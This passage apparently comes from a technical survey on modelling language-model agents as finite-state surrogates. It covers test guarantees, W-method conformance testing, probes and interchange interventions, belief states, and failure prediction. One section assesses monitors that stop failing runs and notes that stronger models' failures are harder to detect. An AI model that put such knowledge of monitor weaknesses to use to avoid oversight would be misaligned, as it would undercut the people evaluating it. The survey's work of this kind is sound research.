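The paper also reports results for eight language models on logic puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but had a compression precision of only 0.21. The paper's text states that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). These models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to today's agents.

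### Testing whether merged histories belong together

Vafa and colleagues knew the true machine and tested the network against it. Someone who has built a surrogate can turn the test round and use the agent's behaviour as the standard:

1. Choose two histories that the surrogate puts in the same state but that differ as much as possible in other ways. For example, one might come from early in a run and the other from after several errors.
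2. For each history, restore the transcript and the environment, and let the agent continue.
3. Compare the continuations, using the surrogate's own labels. If they reliably differ, the surrogate has merged histories that it should have kept apart.

The flawed surrogate for the looping coding agent puts the histories "test, read" and "test, read, edit, read" in the same state. The agent edits after the first history and tests after the second, so checking one more step is enough to show that the surrogate should not have merged them.

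Other cases require longer continuations. One is the agent that plans a fix or a report and then has a 2% chance of submitting it at each step. A first-order chain puts the histories "plan fix, search" and "plan report, search" in the same state. If the modeller records only the next step, they need 149 runs from the first history for a 95% chance of seeing even one submission. If the agent continues to the end, every run from the first history submits a fix and every run from the second submits a report. Five runs from each are then enough, because a perfect split would occur less than 1% of the time if the history made no difference.

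If the two histories leave different files behind, the agent may act differently only because its tools return different results. The tester should rule this out by supplying the same tool results after both histories, unless the surrogate models the whole loop rather than just the agent's policy, in which case the difference counts as an error.

### What a random sample can guarantee

If the surrogate and a deterministic agent disagree on a share ε of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent random tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and n = 299, that is 4.95%. So if we see no disagreement in 299 random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one disagreement needs 473 tests to reach the same conclusion.

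The calculation assumes that nobody changes the surrogate during testing. In practice, people often fix it after each disagreement and test again, which gives a bad surrogate several chances to pass by luck. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) corrects for this by using more tests in each round. In round i, the number is

n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

where δ is the accepted chance of ever passing a surrogate whose error rate is above ε. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first round needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. The formula halves the chance of a mistake with each round, so the total over all rounds stays below δ.

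The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the tests. On other inputs, the surrogate could be wrong every time. Random tests, like recorded runs, can also miss rare situations. An auditor worried about a rare but destructive action should therefore set up situations that might provoke it and report those results separately.

A 2023 competition provided a good example of errors that random tests would miss. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge of extracting simple models from trained neural networks. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won, and they describe their entry in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. For one network, they extracted an 18-state machine with an error rate of 0.0002% on the competition's hidden test data. At that rate, about 1.5 million random tests from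 the same source would be needed for a 95% chance of finding an error. But a stronger search found many counterexamples, and the machine grew substantially as the algorithm accounted for them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a simple rule imperfectly.

For another network, an 8-state machine had 100% accuracy, yet stronger testing produced a machine with 10 states. Some networks had no compact description. One machine with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12%, and expanding it to 7,708 states reduced the error rate only to 0.075%. A low error rate on a test set is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has the right states.

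In the earlier paper *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues used the extracted machine to guide the search for counterexamples, and found counterexamples to machines that other extraction methods had produced. Guided tests can reach rare states much faster than random ones. If reaching a state takes four particular inputs in a row and there are 20 possible inputs, a random sequence has a 1 in 160,000 chance of starting with them. A guided test can look up those four inputs in the extracted machine and start with them.

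### The W-method

Conformance testing can also provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on a distribution of inputs. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the classic approach, called the W-method, which dates from the 1970s. Each test joins three parts:

- a sequence that leads the surrogate to one of its states;
- a middle sequence of up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs;
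- a continuation from a fixed set that can tell any two of the surrogate's states apart.

If a deterministic system passes every test and has at most k more states than the surrogate, it agrees with the surrogate on all sequences, however long.

For the three-state machine that rejects two edits in a row, the sequences that reach its states are the empty one, "e" and "ee". The empty continuation and "e" are enough to tell the states apart. With k = 0, the middle part is empty, "e" or "t". Combining the three parts and removing duplicates leaves 11 tests, and no other machine with up to three states can pass them all.

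These are the same 11 sequences that filled the L* table for this machine, so repeating them after L* has finished can't reveal anything new. To find a mistake, the tester has to allow for at least one extra state, which raises the number of tests to 23.

The number of tests grows very quickly with more inputs. The first input in the middle part tests a transition, and up to k more inputs follow it. With 20 inputs and three extra states, each transition has 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 possible middle parts. The table shows the total number of tests, before removing duplicates, for a surrogate with 25 states and ten distinguishing continuations.

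| Extra states allowed | Middle sequences after each transition | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,250 |
| 1 | 21 | 105,250 |
| 2 | 421 | 2,105,250 |
| 3 | 8,421 | 42,105,250 |

*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes a variant that needs less testing because it uses only the continuations relevant to the state the test should have reached. But *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) notes that the exponential growth with the number of extra states is unavoidable.

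Three extra states is also a very optimistic limit for an agent. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. For example, tracking whether an agent is in the right directory could add 25 states to a 25-state surrogate. There would then be about 7 × 10³³ middle sequences, each up to 26 inputs long.

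The same paper shows, however, that existing test suites also detect errors in many much larger machines. This depends on whether a few inputs are enough to get from the histories in the suite to every hidden state. A flag that flips after one failed command is therefore easier to test for than a fault that appears only after 50 ordinary steps.

To use the method on an agent, the tester needs a surrogate of the agent's policy that takes tool results and user messages as inputs. The tests are as hard to set up as the queries for L*, and running even the 5,250 tests in the first row would be expensive.

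### Why no general procedure can certify a match

Assumptions like these are still needed even with access to a network's weights. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) study recurrent networks that assign a probability to each sequence. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network is equivalent to a given probabilistic finite-state machine. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and assumes exact arithmetic.

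For any computer program, we can build a network that simulates it while processing a sequence. While the program runs, the network has a ½ probability of stopping at each step, like a simple one-state machine. If the program halts, the network's probabilities change, so the network and the machine are equivalent exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm for deciding equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two models in general either, because the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

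If a network is consistent, meaning that its probabilities for all finite sequences add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the two models give some sequence probabilities that differ by more than a chosen amount c. It compares the models on one sequence after another until the sequences checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both models. The probabilities of any remaining sequence can't differ by more than c. This works for any computable activation function, but no algorithm can check in general whether a ReLU network is consistent.

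A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this one is NP-hard even for sequences up to a fixed length, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. They argue that this result extends to LSTMs, GRUs (a related design), and networks with limited numerical precision. Marzouk adds that the results for probabilistic automata also apply to hidden Markov models.

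Real networks have limited precision, so they have finitely many states and the impossibility proof doesn't apply to them directly. But a hidden vector of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has about 10⁹⁶³ possible values, far too many to check one by one. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easy to compare with a machine.

The largest difference in the probability of any single run is also a poor measure of fidelity for long runs. Suppose the agent produces each of 2³⁰ runs with equal probability, and the surrogate does the same with 2³⁰ other runs. They never produce the same run, yet the probability of any given run differs between them by less than one in a billion.

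### Agents that choose at random

A single mismatch is a counterexample only if the agent always does the same thing after the same history. Suppose that after a given history, an agent edits code 70% of the time and runs tests 30% of the time. Two independent samples would match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so an action sampled from even a perfect surrogate would differ from the agent's 42% of the time. The tester therefore has to run the agent repeatedly from the same history and compare how often it takes each action with the surrogate's probabilities.

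Setting the language model to always choose its most likely output makes testing easier, but it changes the agent. An agent that normally runs tests 30% of the time might then never run them.

The number of runs needed depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the surrogate gives "edit" a probability of 60% and the true figure is 70%, about 181 runs from that history give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two histories with true probabilities of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs from each, because both probabilities have to be estimated. Halving the difference roughly quadruples these numbers.

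Comparing many labels at once needs more care because sampling noise has a larger effect. One common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With 100 runs and two labels at 70% and 30%, sampling noise alone would put even a perfect surrogate at an average distance of about 4 percentage points. With 24 equally likely labels, the average would be 19 points, and reducing it to 5 would take almost 1,500 runs. The tester can find the baseline by drawing as many samples from the surrogate as there were runs and measuring how far those samples are from the surrogate's own probabilities. Only a distance well above that baseline suggests a real error.

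A tester can run the agent once from each of many histories and check the surrogate's average calibration, which may take less computation. When the surrogate predicts "edit" with 50% probability, the agent should edit about half the time. The flawed surrogate of the looping coding agent passes this test perfectly, although its 50% is wrong after every read. Calibration checks can miss this kind of error unless the tester separates the histories by something the surrogate ignores, such as the label before the read.

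Repetition also multiplies the number of runs needed for systematic testing. With one extra state, the W-method example has 105,250 tests, which would take about 19 million runs at 181 runs each. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, and to automata with whole-number weights. Testers would still need repeated runs, because they can only estimate an agent's probabilities from samples. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) develops a method that learns machines by querying systems that respond at random. It uses statistical tests to decide whether two traces are equivalent, so its conclusions also depend on the number of samples.

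For a language-model agent, a more realistic plan is to choose about 50 histories on which the surrogate is likely to fail and run the agent 200 times from each. That takes 10,000 runs, which is practical if each stops after one step. At the 5% level, a perfect surrogate would still fail two or three of the 50 tests by chance, so the tester should repeat every failed test with fresh runs before changing the surrogate.

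## Testing whether the states exist inside the network

Behavioural tests can't show how the looping coding agent chooses its action after a read. It could check which action came just before the read, or it could count the reads so far and edit if the number is odd, because the first read follows a test, the second follows an edit, and so on. Both rules produce the same trace, and the four-state machine fits both perfectly.

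The difference matters if the agent's software trims old steps from a long transcript. Suppose the steps so far are test, read, edit, read, test, read, and the software drops the first two. An agent that looks at the step before the latest read still makes an edit, but one that counts reads finds two instead of three and runs the tests.

### How transformers skip the states

A finite-state machine processes 100 symbols in 100 steps, and each step depends on the previous state. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can still reproduce the state sequence of any finite-state machine for inputs up to a chosen length.

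One shortcut is to combine steps. Each symbol corresponds to a rule that maps every state to its successor. The network can merge the rules for neighbouring symbols in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 128 symbols, and the network can compute the state after step 37 without first computing the state after step 36.

Another shortcut is counting. A two-state machine tells whether a string has an odd number of 1s by flipping a single bit at every 1. A transformer can instead add up all the 1s in one layer and then check whether the total is odd. For a string of 100 digits, the total can be any number from 0 to 100, and nothing in the two-state machine corresponds to it.

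Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 machines on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, as we would expect if the network counts the 1s. The number of 1s in a training sequence is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so the network had almost no chance to learn that 21 is odd. Accuracy also dropped on longer sequences, whereas an LSTM stayed perfect on both tests.

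Liu and colleagues don't claim to know which shortcut each network learned. They found that transformers generalised much better when trained to write out intermediate states and focus on recent ones. A language-model agent that records its progress in text may therefore be closer to a real state machine than one that works out each action in a single pass.

### Reading a state and swapping it

Researchers use two main kinds of evidence to look for a state inside a network. The first is a probe, like the one that found the current intersection in the Manhattan experiment. A linear probe has the form

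predicted state = Wᵀa + b

where a is the vector of activations (the numbers the network computes internally), and W and b are fitted to examples. For the coding agent, a researcher could record the activations at each read and fit a probe to tell whether the read followed a test or an edit.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The Manhattan networks, for instance, often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, even though the probe could usually identify the intersection. Similarly, the activations probably contain some information about the previous action simply because it is in the transcript.

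The second kind of evidence is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one run (the source) into another (the base). If v is a direction of length 1 that supposedly encodes the state, the new activations are

a_new = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Suppose the base history is "test, read", so the agent is about to edit, and the source history is "test, read, edit, read", so the agent is about to test. Let the activations be (3, 4, 5) in the base and (−3, −4, 2) in the source, with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The value along v is 5 in the base and −5 in the source, so the swap subtracts 10v = (6, 8, 0) from the base, which gives (−3, −4, 5). The swap doesn't change the transcript or the third number, which might encode something else, such as the file name.

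The four-state machine makes a clear prediction for this swap and for three related ones:

| Swap | Predicted next action |
|---|---|
| "test, read" receives the state of "test, read, edit, read" | Test instead of edit |
| "test, read, edit, read" receives the state of "test, read" | Edit instead of test |
| "test, read" receives the state of "test, read, edit, read, test, read" | Edit, as before |
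| The first swap, along a random direction | Edit, as before |

It also helps to let the agent continue after the first swap. The machine predicts that the agent will test, read, and then edit. An agent that recounts the reads in its transcript at every step would find two after the second read, so it would run the tests again instead of editing. If that happens, the swapped value affects the next action, but the agent doesn't store it as a state and update it.

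Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network does what the surrogate predicts. Researchers should report it separately for swaps that ought to change the action, because if these make up only half of the total, a network unaffected by every swap still scores 50%. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) similarly requires proposed states both to predict transitions in held-out data and to have state-specific effects under intervention.

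### Whether swaps can mislead

The researcher still has to find the direction v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

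Both sides discuss a toy network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. In ordinary runs only the third unit affects the output, because the first has an output weight of 0 and the second always holds 0.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the first hidden unit differs by 4 between the runs. Swapping along a direction that mixes the first two units equally spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, but the change came entirely through the second unit, which does nothing in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues' strongest point is that a swap can produce the predicted behaviour through a path the network doesn't normally use.

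To detect such cases, they remove the part of v that the next layer ignores and check whether the rest still has the same effect. The strongest reply, from Wu and colleagues, is that this test also rejects correct explanations. Swapping the third unit alone, clearly the right choice here, gives an output of 5, but they get only 1.8 after removing the ignored part. They argue that ordinary inputs also cause variation along directions the next layer ignores, so a correct direction will usually lie partly along those directions.

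However, their example depends on whether the remaining part of v is rescaled to length 1. They say that Makelov and colleagues do this and that it makes the gap larger. In the toy network, rescaling closes the gap, since the output goes back to 5. But the test still can't separate the two directions. Without rescaling, the outputs are 1.8 for the right direction and 2.6 for the misleading one, and with rescaling both are 5.

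Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real networks. In one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, swaps in the layers in question gave the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves the task with 91.6% accuracy. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find the relevant structure rather than an illusion, and report a success rate of about 85% in their own work on another model.

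The original worry seems legitimate even though the proposed test is poor. Copying a naturally occurring value from the source doesn't prevent the problem, because the toy swap also copies such a value. The researcher also has to check that the parts of the network that carry the effect vary in ordinary runs. In the toy network, the second unit is 2 after the swap and 0 at all other times.

### Networks that hold beliefs instead of states

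A diagram can have the right states and still omit the probability of being in each one, which a network needs to predict well. That probability can take many values even when the diagram has only two states. Suppose an agent is either on track or stuck, and stays in the same condition with probability 0.9 at each step. Its tests fail 30% of the time when it is on track and 80% of the time when it is stuck. An observer who starts with a 50% chance that the agent is stuck should, after one failed test, put the chance that it will be stuck at the next step at 68%. A second failure raises this to 78%, while a pass instead lowers it to 40%.

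This probability distribution over the hidden states is called a belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting label x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief after x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn these beliefs when trained only to predict the next symbol. One of their HMMs, Mess3, has three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, which a linear probe recovered from the network's 64 final activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the recovered pattern collapsed to the centre.

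In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information as the belief, so the network might represent only the probabilities. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, makes it possible to tell the difference. Some of its 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol probabilities explained 31%. The probe found these beliefs only when it used activations from all the layers together.

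Extracting an automaton from such a network, by clustering or with quantised bottlenecks, rounds the beliefs to a limited number of values. The automaton may be accurate enough for prediction, but its states are regions of a continuous space, and their number depends partly on how finely the method divides that space. The probe also doesn't identify a unique state diagram, since infinitely many HMMs can generate the same sequences.

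#### The best probe can be useless for steering

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so with the same Mess3 network. They compared an ordinary regression probe with a ridge probe, which adds a penalty λ for large weights. For n examples, the weight on each principal direction of the activations is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

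Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight. A direction with covariance 1 and variance 4 gets a weight of 0.25, while a nearly constant direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes these weights to 0.24 and 0.01.

The ordinary probe recovered the beliefs with about 40 times less squared error than the ridge probe, but shifting the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Shifting them along the ridge probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as expected, with about 110 times less squared error than the ordinary probe. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by testing which value worked best for steering, so the ridge probe's success partly reflects that choice. Its directions were also fairly close to those that DAS found. The network therefore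 seems to use something like a belief, but the probe that recovered the beliefs most accurately did not find the directions the network uses. The results were similar for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B.

### Language models that predict HMM sequences

A language model can predict an HMM's output without being trained on it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025), Dai, Gao and colleagues gave models up to 2,048 symbols from an HMM in the prompt and had them predict the next one. In many of the 234 settings tested, the models were nearly as accurate as an algorithm given the HMM's true parameters. They did best when the sequences were fairly predictable and the starting state soon stopped affecting later hidden states.

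Good predictions don't show whether a model represents the hidden states. In those easier settings, a predictor that uses only the most recent symbols does nearly as well as the best one. Dai and colleagues also conjecture that the models may do something similar to spectral learning. This method estimates a matrix for each symbol from the frequencies of short sequences and multiplies the matrices to make predictions. It doesn't estimate the HMM's transition or emission probabilities.

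In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside six open models with up to 9 billion parameters, prompting them with 20,000-symbol sequences from 40 HMMs. The main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a Markov chain of order 3 to 5. But at the best layer, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in beliefs, and for two of the four HMM families they explained more than the true next-symbol probabilities could.

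The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief, but using random beliefs did not. When they changed the belief in early layers, later layers often restored the original, so a failed intervention doesn't show that a network lacks the state. They used a map from beliefs to activations instead of reversing a probe, which should avoid the problem of nearly constant directions.

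However, every belief includes information about the next symbol, and that information alone could explain the effect on predictions. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. They also selected HMMs whose output the models could predict well.

Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states, and a probe recovered a noisy version of the correct beliefs. But the probe's R² was only about 0.08 lower on a control model trained with the same states but without the rule for moving between them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identified 13 candidate belief structures in Gemma-2-9B, and only one had support from both prediction and intervention.

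### Latent states inferred from outputs

Researchers can infer a hidden quantity from a model's answers without access to its activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts about the same unknown fact. Some asked how likely it was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to test a patient.

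They assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" are

α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive. They inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably help.

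This supports using z as a summary of behaviour, just as an HMM's hidden state can summarise a trace. But it is weak evidence of a stored state. All 16 prompts contain the same case description, so a model that worked out every answer from scratch would also give related answers. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether an internal state causes the related answers.

The researchers also sampled several pieces of reasoning for the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Part of the relevant state may therefore be in the text, where a researcher can change it by editing the transcript.

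### Agreement on answers and on reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested whether models that give similar answers do so for similar reasons. They compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. To see what an answer depended on, they deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds of "yes" changed.

For the median pair of models, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variation in the other's. The effects of deletions on one model explained 45% of the variation in their effects on the other, or 17% when the researchers deleted single words. Attention patterns also matched closely between models, but they gave almost no indication of which deletions mattered.

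Some of the agreement on answers arises because both models often answer correctly. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", agreement was 50% on log-odds and 43% on sentence deletions. Among the subset that both models answered correctly, it was 21% on log-odds and 56% on deletions. So agreement on answers doesn't reliably show agreement on reasons, but the size and direction of the gap depend on which questions are included.

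These surrogates are language models, so the figures may not carry over to state machines, but the same test works for both. For example, if we delete the first read from "test, read, edit, read, test, read", a second-order chain still predicts an edit next. A coding agent that looks one step back also edits, but one that counts its reads runs the tests instead.

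## What a tested model can be relied on for

A surrogate model can be good enough to show how an agent usually works but nearly useless for guaranteeing that the agent won't delete customer data, because a guarantee requires much more evidence.

### Describing past runs

A description only has to match the kinds of runs already recorded. If a surrogate has a good cross-entropy on tasks it wasn't fitted to, and it generates runs of realistic length, it is reasonable to use it to find loops, bottlenecks and common routes.

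A description can also help another model. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini predict the next label in retail customer-service runs. It was right 27.6% of the time given only the run so far. Adding the surrogate's probabilities for the current state and 15 likely continuations raised this to 65.1%, while adding the complete diagram raised it to only 52.2%. In a separate test on retail runs, the last-action machine reached 72.6% without a language model, so the language model may add nothing for this purpose.

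### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues also used their machines to predict which runs would fail. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, because the machines permit nearly every step of both failed and successful runs. Other features worked much better. Some measured surprise, such as a run's cross-entropy and its most surprising step. Others described each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. A classifier using these features scored 0.941 on the telecom tasks, 0.903 on WebArena, 0.894 on a safety benchmark called ATBench and 0.799 on SWE-agent.

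It is less clear how much of this comes from the state machine. On SWE-agent, a classifier with run length, entropy and label counts scored 0.720, well below 0.799. But with the same simple classifier, the per-state features scored only two points higher than a fuller set of sequence features (0.813 versus 0.793).

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A classifier can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bug-fixing tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignored the runs and gave every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it could not distinguish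 a failed run from a successful run of the same task.

The overall score is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. In the two-task example, w is 18%. In the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was at most 0.07%. At that share, replacing guesses with perfect detection within tasks would raise the pooled score by only about 0.0003, if comparisons across tasks stayed the same.

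They measured both kinds of AUROC on about 80,000 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models.

| Information the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for that task and model | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The later rows include only runs that lasted that long, but the score also rose with depth in a fixed set of runs.

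Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then rebuilt Cho and colleagues' method. On complete SWE-agent runs, it scored 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, it scored 0.565 overall and 0.507 within tasks, barely better than guessing.

This means that 0.94 on the telecom tasks shouldn't be read as the chance of recognising a failing run. On the same customer-service benchmark, a predictor that used only the results of other attempts at the same task reached a median of 0.855. Cho and colleagues' random split may also have let their classifier learn which tasks are hard from other attempts at them. The published scores may still reflect more than task difficulty, because a complete run contains far more information than its first turn.

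Knowing which tasks are hard still helps in deciding where to spend computing time. In one replay of recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured promising tasks solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took tasks in turn.

### Stopping a run early

A monitor that stops failing runs has to distinguish between runs of the same task. Cho and colleagues tested a simple one on SWE-agent, which flags a run if it keeps returning to earlier states and has visited a minimum number of different states. On average, it had seen 32% of the run when it raised the alarm. Its F1 score was 0.904, where F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that fail) and recall (the share of failing runs that it flags):

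F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

But 84.3% of these runs fail, so flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.914, which is slightly better. The monitor's precision of 85.9% and recall of 95.5% imply the following for 1,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 843 runs that fail | 805 | 38 |
| 157 runs that succeed | 132 | 25 |

The monitor would therefore stop about 84% of the runs that were going to succeed.

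Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem with F1 and also report an AUROC of 0.66 for their features a quarter of the way through the run. That is better than chance, but the quarter point can't be identified until the run ends. In the rebuilt version, the features scored 0.630 at 25% of the run and 0.566 after a similar fixed number of turns. The run's final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the apparent predictive power probably came from information that a live monitor would not have.

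Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs to save enough tokens to solve more tasks. In their main replay, the within-task AUROC had to be about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that only flags runs for a person to review might be useful at a lower accuracy, since a false alarm would do less harm.

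Monitoring may also get harder as agents improve. Across 17 models, failures within tasks were harder to predict for more capable models. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

### Forecasting reliability over a session

A forecast of many successes in a row depends on whether failures cluster. Suppose an AI model answers every question correctly in a good state and half of them in a bad state. After each question, it moves from good to bad with probability 0.02 and from bad to good with probability 0.08. It is then in the bad state 20% of the time and gets 90% of questions right. Its chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 58%, compared with 0.9²⁰ = 12% if the outcomes were independent.

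In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered reading questions in one long conversation and did programming tasks in another, with the full history in its context. The researchers recorded only whether each answer was right. In their HMM, the hidden state changes between tasks, and the chance of success depends on the state and the type of task.

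The model chosen for Claude's reading questions has three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Once fitted, it stays in these states for about 45, 21 and 16 tasks at a time, which looks like strong evidence that Claude alternates between more and less reliable periods.

The comparison with simpler models is much less impressive. The researchers fitted each model to the first 70% of a session and scored it by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rest. The one-state model, which has no memory, scored −72.427 and the three-state model scored −72.215, so the three-state model assigned the actual outcomes a probability only about 1.24 times as high. In two of the four sessions, the one-state model scored best.

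Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues argue that ignoring dependence makes reliability estimates overconfident, since their HMM gives wider intervals than a model with independent outcomes. However, much of the extra width seems to come from fitting more parameters. On simulated data with no dependence, the HMM's interval was 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for the independent model. For Claude's reading questions, the HMM's interval was 0.218 wide in the original order and 0.228 after they shuffled the outcomes, which should have destroyed any dependence on order.

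The published transition probabilities between the three states also imply that Claude would eventually get only about 69% of reading questions right, although the estimate for the next question is 89%, even after shuffling. The estimates for the two worse states probably rest on few observations.

The method can work when dependence is strong. On simulated data with persistent states, the HMM's log score was about 21 points better than the independent model's. Before using it for a real forecast, a modeller should check that it beats the independent model on entire new sessions and that the advantage disappears when the order is shuffled.

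### Steps with too little data

A forecast's reliability also depends on how much data there is for each transition. Suppose an agent visited a state 1,000 times, editing a file on 995 visits and deleting one on the other 5. A forecast of what happens after a deletion would then rest on only five examples, even though there is plenty of data on the state itself.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measure this with "blind-spot mass", the share of all steps that fall in states with fewer than τ observations. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s and n is the total number of steps,

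B(τ) = Σ N(s)/n, summed over the states with N(s) < τ

They define a second version in the same way for state–action pairs. Their data is a company's purchasing log with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. People and ordinary software produced it, so the figures describe a workflow that an agent might take over and not the behaviour of an agent. With τ = 1,000, the results were:

| What the state includes | States | State–action pairs | Blind-spot mass, states | Blind-spot mass, pairs |
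|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and invoice rule | 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Also value, and whether a person or system acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

The threshold also matters a lot. With the finest states, the figure for pairs is 12.5% at τ = 1,000 but 1.7% at τ = 50. A threshold of 50 may be enough to find the usual next step, but it is far too low to support a claim about rare mistakes.

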